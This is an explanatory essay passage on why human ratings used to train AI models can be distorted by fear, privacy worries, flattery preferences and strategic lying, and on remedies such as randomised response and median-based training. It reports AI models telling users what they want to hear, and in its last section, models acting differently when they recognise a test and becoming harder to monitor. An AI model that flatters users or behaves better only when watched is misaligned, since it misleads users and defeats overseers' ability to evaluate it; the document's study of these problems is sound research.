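Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study of privacy policies, which found that six leading American companies train their models on users' conversations and that not all of them let people opt out. Christakis (2026) also describes such training as the norm in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* He writes that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others, who wrongly assume they have privacy, to reveal too much.

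In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a companion that would remember what they said, and to the others as a stranger that would forget.

| When talking about loneliness | "I'll remember" | "I won't remember" | Statistically significant? |
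|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with opening up, out of 7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Self-reported honesty, out of 7 | 6.4 | 6.6 | No |
| Average length of answers | 73 words | 86 words | No |

The difference in comfort appeared only among people who were asked about loneliness on the first day. Those who had already chatted about books and music were about equally comfortable with either version. Some people who talked to the companion said they had kept their answers vague. But the companion also promised closeness, which some found intrusive, so memory alone may not explain the difference. People who are not fully honest in their answers also may not admit it when a researcher asks.

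Other people say too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that oversharing was common among 188 people who answered a chatbot's questions on a sensitive topic. Until something reminds them, people may forget that a company is storing what they type. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel added to a chatbot, and seven participants said it had made them more careful. One now removes personal details from prompts or replaces them with false ones. A developer that trains on those prompts cannot easily tell which details are false.

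People's behavior when nobody is keeping a record is hard to study because there is no data on it. Researchers often use public collections of real conversations, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) warns that the people in them may have acted differently because they knew they were taking part in research.

These experiments are about what people reveal about themselves, not which answers they prefer. A man who hides his illness from a chatbot might still rate its advice honestly. But he might also avoid asking about the illness at all, and if others like him do the same, the developer gets no ratings on the subject from the people who know most about it.

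### Employees and citizens

Employees can avoid their employer's system by using another one. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while 40% of companies had an official subscription. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office workers had used AI tools at work that they thought their employer did not permit. The figure was 72% at organisations with at least 1,500 employees and 60% at smaller ones.

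If an employer trained its own assistant on records from its official chatbot, the records would leave out the work that employees prefer to do elsewhere. But many employees may use a personal account because it works better or because their company doesn't provide a chatbot. The surveys can't separate these motives from a wish to avoid being watched, and they don't measure whether monitored employees rate answers differently. An employee asked to rate the personnel department's chatbot might well praise it if she thought the department would see her name. She might also exaggerate its faults to get it replaced, as Rasmusen's objection to Kuran would suggest.

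Karpa's survey experiment in Kazakhstan gives a rough idea of how raters who fear their government might behave, although his respondents did not rate AI. When he reminded them of surveillance, more of them refused to answer. A rater who has to pick A or B can't refuse, so the same fear may lead to a false answer. Developers could add a "prefer not to say" button. A rise in its use on political questions would at least be a warning, though frightened raters might avoid the button if using it looked disloyal.

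A rater who marks down criticism of a government may be following instructions rather than hiding an opinion. For example, a Chinese company might tell its raters to penalise answers that break the country's content rules. The resulting ratings would mislead the company only if it took them for the raters' own opinions.

### Errors that look like fear

A reward model can be wrong even when every rater is honest. To distinguish errors caused by fear from other errors, it helps to consider what would change if nobody could trace a rating to the rater.

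| Cause of the error | What the rater privately thinks | Effect of making her ratings untraceable |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | She prefers A but chooses B | She chooses A more often |
| Taste for flattery | She prefers the answer that agrees with her | None |
| Unrepresentative raters | She prefers what she chooses, but most users don't | None |
| Honest disagreement | She prefers A, and her colleague prefers B | None |
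| No opinion | She has no settled preference | Her choices still vary |

**Flattery** has probably had the most attention. AI models often tell users what they want to hear, and a common explanation is that raters reward them for it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists earlier studies in which people or automatic judges favoured answers that were longer, sounded more confident or agreed with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of ratings and found a preference for agreement only with certain combinations of claims, users and instructions, so the usual explanation is too simple. Reward models can also add a bias of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that features such as wordiness correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, which means that people slightly disliked what the reward models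 favoured.

Unrepresentative raters and honest disagreement cause problems because developers usually merge everyone's ratings into one reward model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from an AI model. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Even those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. A choice between two answers doesn't record why the rater made it, so it can't show which of these things she wanted or whether she was afraid.

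Some ratings may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. This rater resembles Citizen 0, who answers "don't know" truthfully. In a set of harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

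Removing inconsistent raters could give frightened raters more influence, because someone who always picks the safe answer is perfectly consistent. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are honest and consistent, 40 are erratic, and 20 are frightened and consistent. If the developer removes the erratic raters, the frightened raters' share rises from 20% to 33%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that consistency checks can't catch people who consistently apply a standard the developer didn't intend.

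### Making it safe to answer honestly

An employer that penalises raters for disagreeing with one another can remove that penalty by paying them for their time instead. It can still catch careless raters with questions that have a right answer, such as which of two sums is correct. These changes won't reassure a rater who fears her government or her neighbours.

Anonymous rating can help with those fears if raters believe in it. In the pension example, the penalty is 2 units if the rater is certain that someone will trace her choice. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the penalty counts for only 1 unit, which cancels her preference for A, and she chooses A half the time. If she thinks the chance is 10%, she chooses A 69% of the time, close to the honest 73%. But a promise of anonymity may not convince raters. In Kazakhstan, a promise of encryption hardly changed how people answered. A contractor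 also has to know whom to pay, and it can't easily dismiss careless raters without knowing who they are.

Raters who don't trust promises can be protected by a coin toss. Each rater tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she chooses honestly between A and B. If it lands tails, she tosses again and chooses A for heads or B for tails. Anyone who sees that she chose A can't be sure that she meant it. If raters answering honestly would choose A 73% of the time, A will make up about 61.5% of the recorded choices, with 36.5% coming from honest answers and 25% from the second toss. The developer can then estimate the honest figure from the recorded one. Survey researchers have used versions of this method, called randomised response, since the 1960s.

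The method needs nearly five times as many ratings for the same precision. It also protects a single answer much better than a long series. A rater who prefers A will choose A 75% of the time, and one who prefers B will choose A 25% of the time. After a few dozen comparisons on the same subject, a rater's employer could make a good guess at her opinion.

Independent collection means that someone other than the monitor, such as a university, gathers the ratings and passes only the totals to the developer. In the Swiss study by Festic and colleagues, some participants said they held back less than usual because they trusted the university that ran it. Independent collection can remove the fear of an employer or a developer, but a government may be able to demand the records unless the collector destroys the link between names and answers. A developer could instead get honest ratings from emigrants,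 who are usually safer but may differ a lot from the people who stayed.

### Rewarding honest minority answers

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed a different solution in *Science* in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum is a scoring rule for questions whose right answer nobody can check. Each rater gives her own choice and also predicts how many of the others will choose each answer. An answer then earns

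ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions (a geometric mean, to be exact). Raters earn a further reward for accurate predictions.

Suppose that 30% of raters choose A, when raters had predicted 15% on average. Those who chose A each earn ln(30/15) = 0.69 points. The other 70% chose B, which raters had expected 85% to choose, so they each lose 0.19 points. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people expected, which can easily include a minority opinion like A, whereas scoring by agreement would have rewarded B.

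Raters do well by being honest because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A rater who prefers A will usually expect more support for A than her colleagues do, so she expects A to be more popular than they predict. Prelec proved that a rater who reasons this way does best by being honest if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and its members start from the same background beliefs.

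The rule depends on everyone else being honest, and fear undermines that condition. If most of the 30% hide their view, so that only 5% choose A when raters had predicted 10%, anyone who chooses A loses 0.69 points. She would then score better by hiding her view, even if she faced no punishment. The bonus is also small compared with what a frightened person might lose. If a point is worth a dollar, the honest rater in the first example earns 88 cents more than she would by choosing B, but she could lose her job. Somebody also has to record her choice in order to pay her. The rule compensates people for giving unpopular answers but doesn't remove their reason to hide them, so it suits embarrassed or lazy raters better than frightened ones.

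### Training that resists dishonest raters

Some researchers change the training method instead of the way they collect ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who lie to get the model they want. In one of its examples, with labels added here, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about humour. The first possible answer scores 0.5 on both. The second scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humour. If both raters are honest, the first answer is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in total and the second 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give the first. If the rater who likes brevity also pretends to hate humour, she appears to get nothing from the first answer, and its total falls to 0.5. The developer then trains the model to give the second answer, which is worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5.

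They prove that a single rater can ruin the result of an existing method in the worst case. They also prove that preventing this completely can greatly reduce the benefit. With k raters, any method that never rewards lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible benefit, or as little as 1% with 100 raters.

Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and use the median rather than the average. If five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims to value it at 100, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. A rater can still gain a little by lying because the estimates are uncertain, but the gain shrinks as the number of ratings grows. The guarantee also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently, which may be unrealistic because, for example, it is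 hard to write an answer that is both very short and very thorough.

The method does little for frightened raters. The woman in the pension example wants A to win and chooses B anyway, so taking away the benefits of lying gives her no reason to stop. The median can limit the damage if few people are afraid. Suppose five raters all favour A by 1 unit, but two report −1 out of fear. The average falls to 0.2, but the median stays at 1. If a third rater also reports −1, the median falls to −1, below the average of −0.2.

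### When the model is under observation

Developers can also question a trained model about the rules it is meant to follow. Its approval is weak evidence that the rules are good, or that it will keep to them, because its training may have rewarded approving answers. Tests of its behaviour are more informative, but a model may act differently if it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, based on the Institute's tests of models before release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. Anthropic gives little indication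 of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, and may have no settled opinion to hide, but good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.
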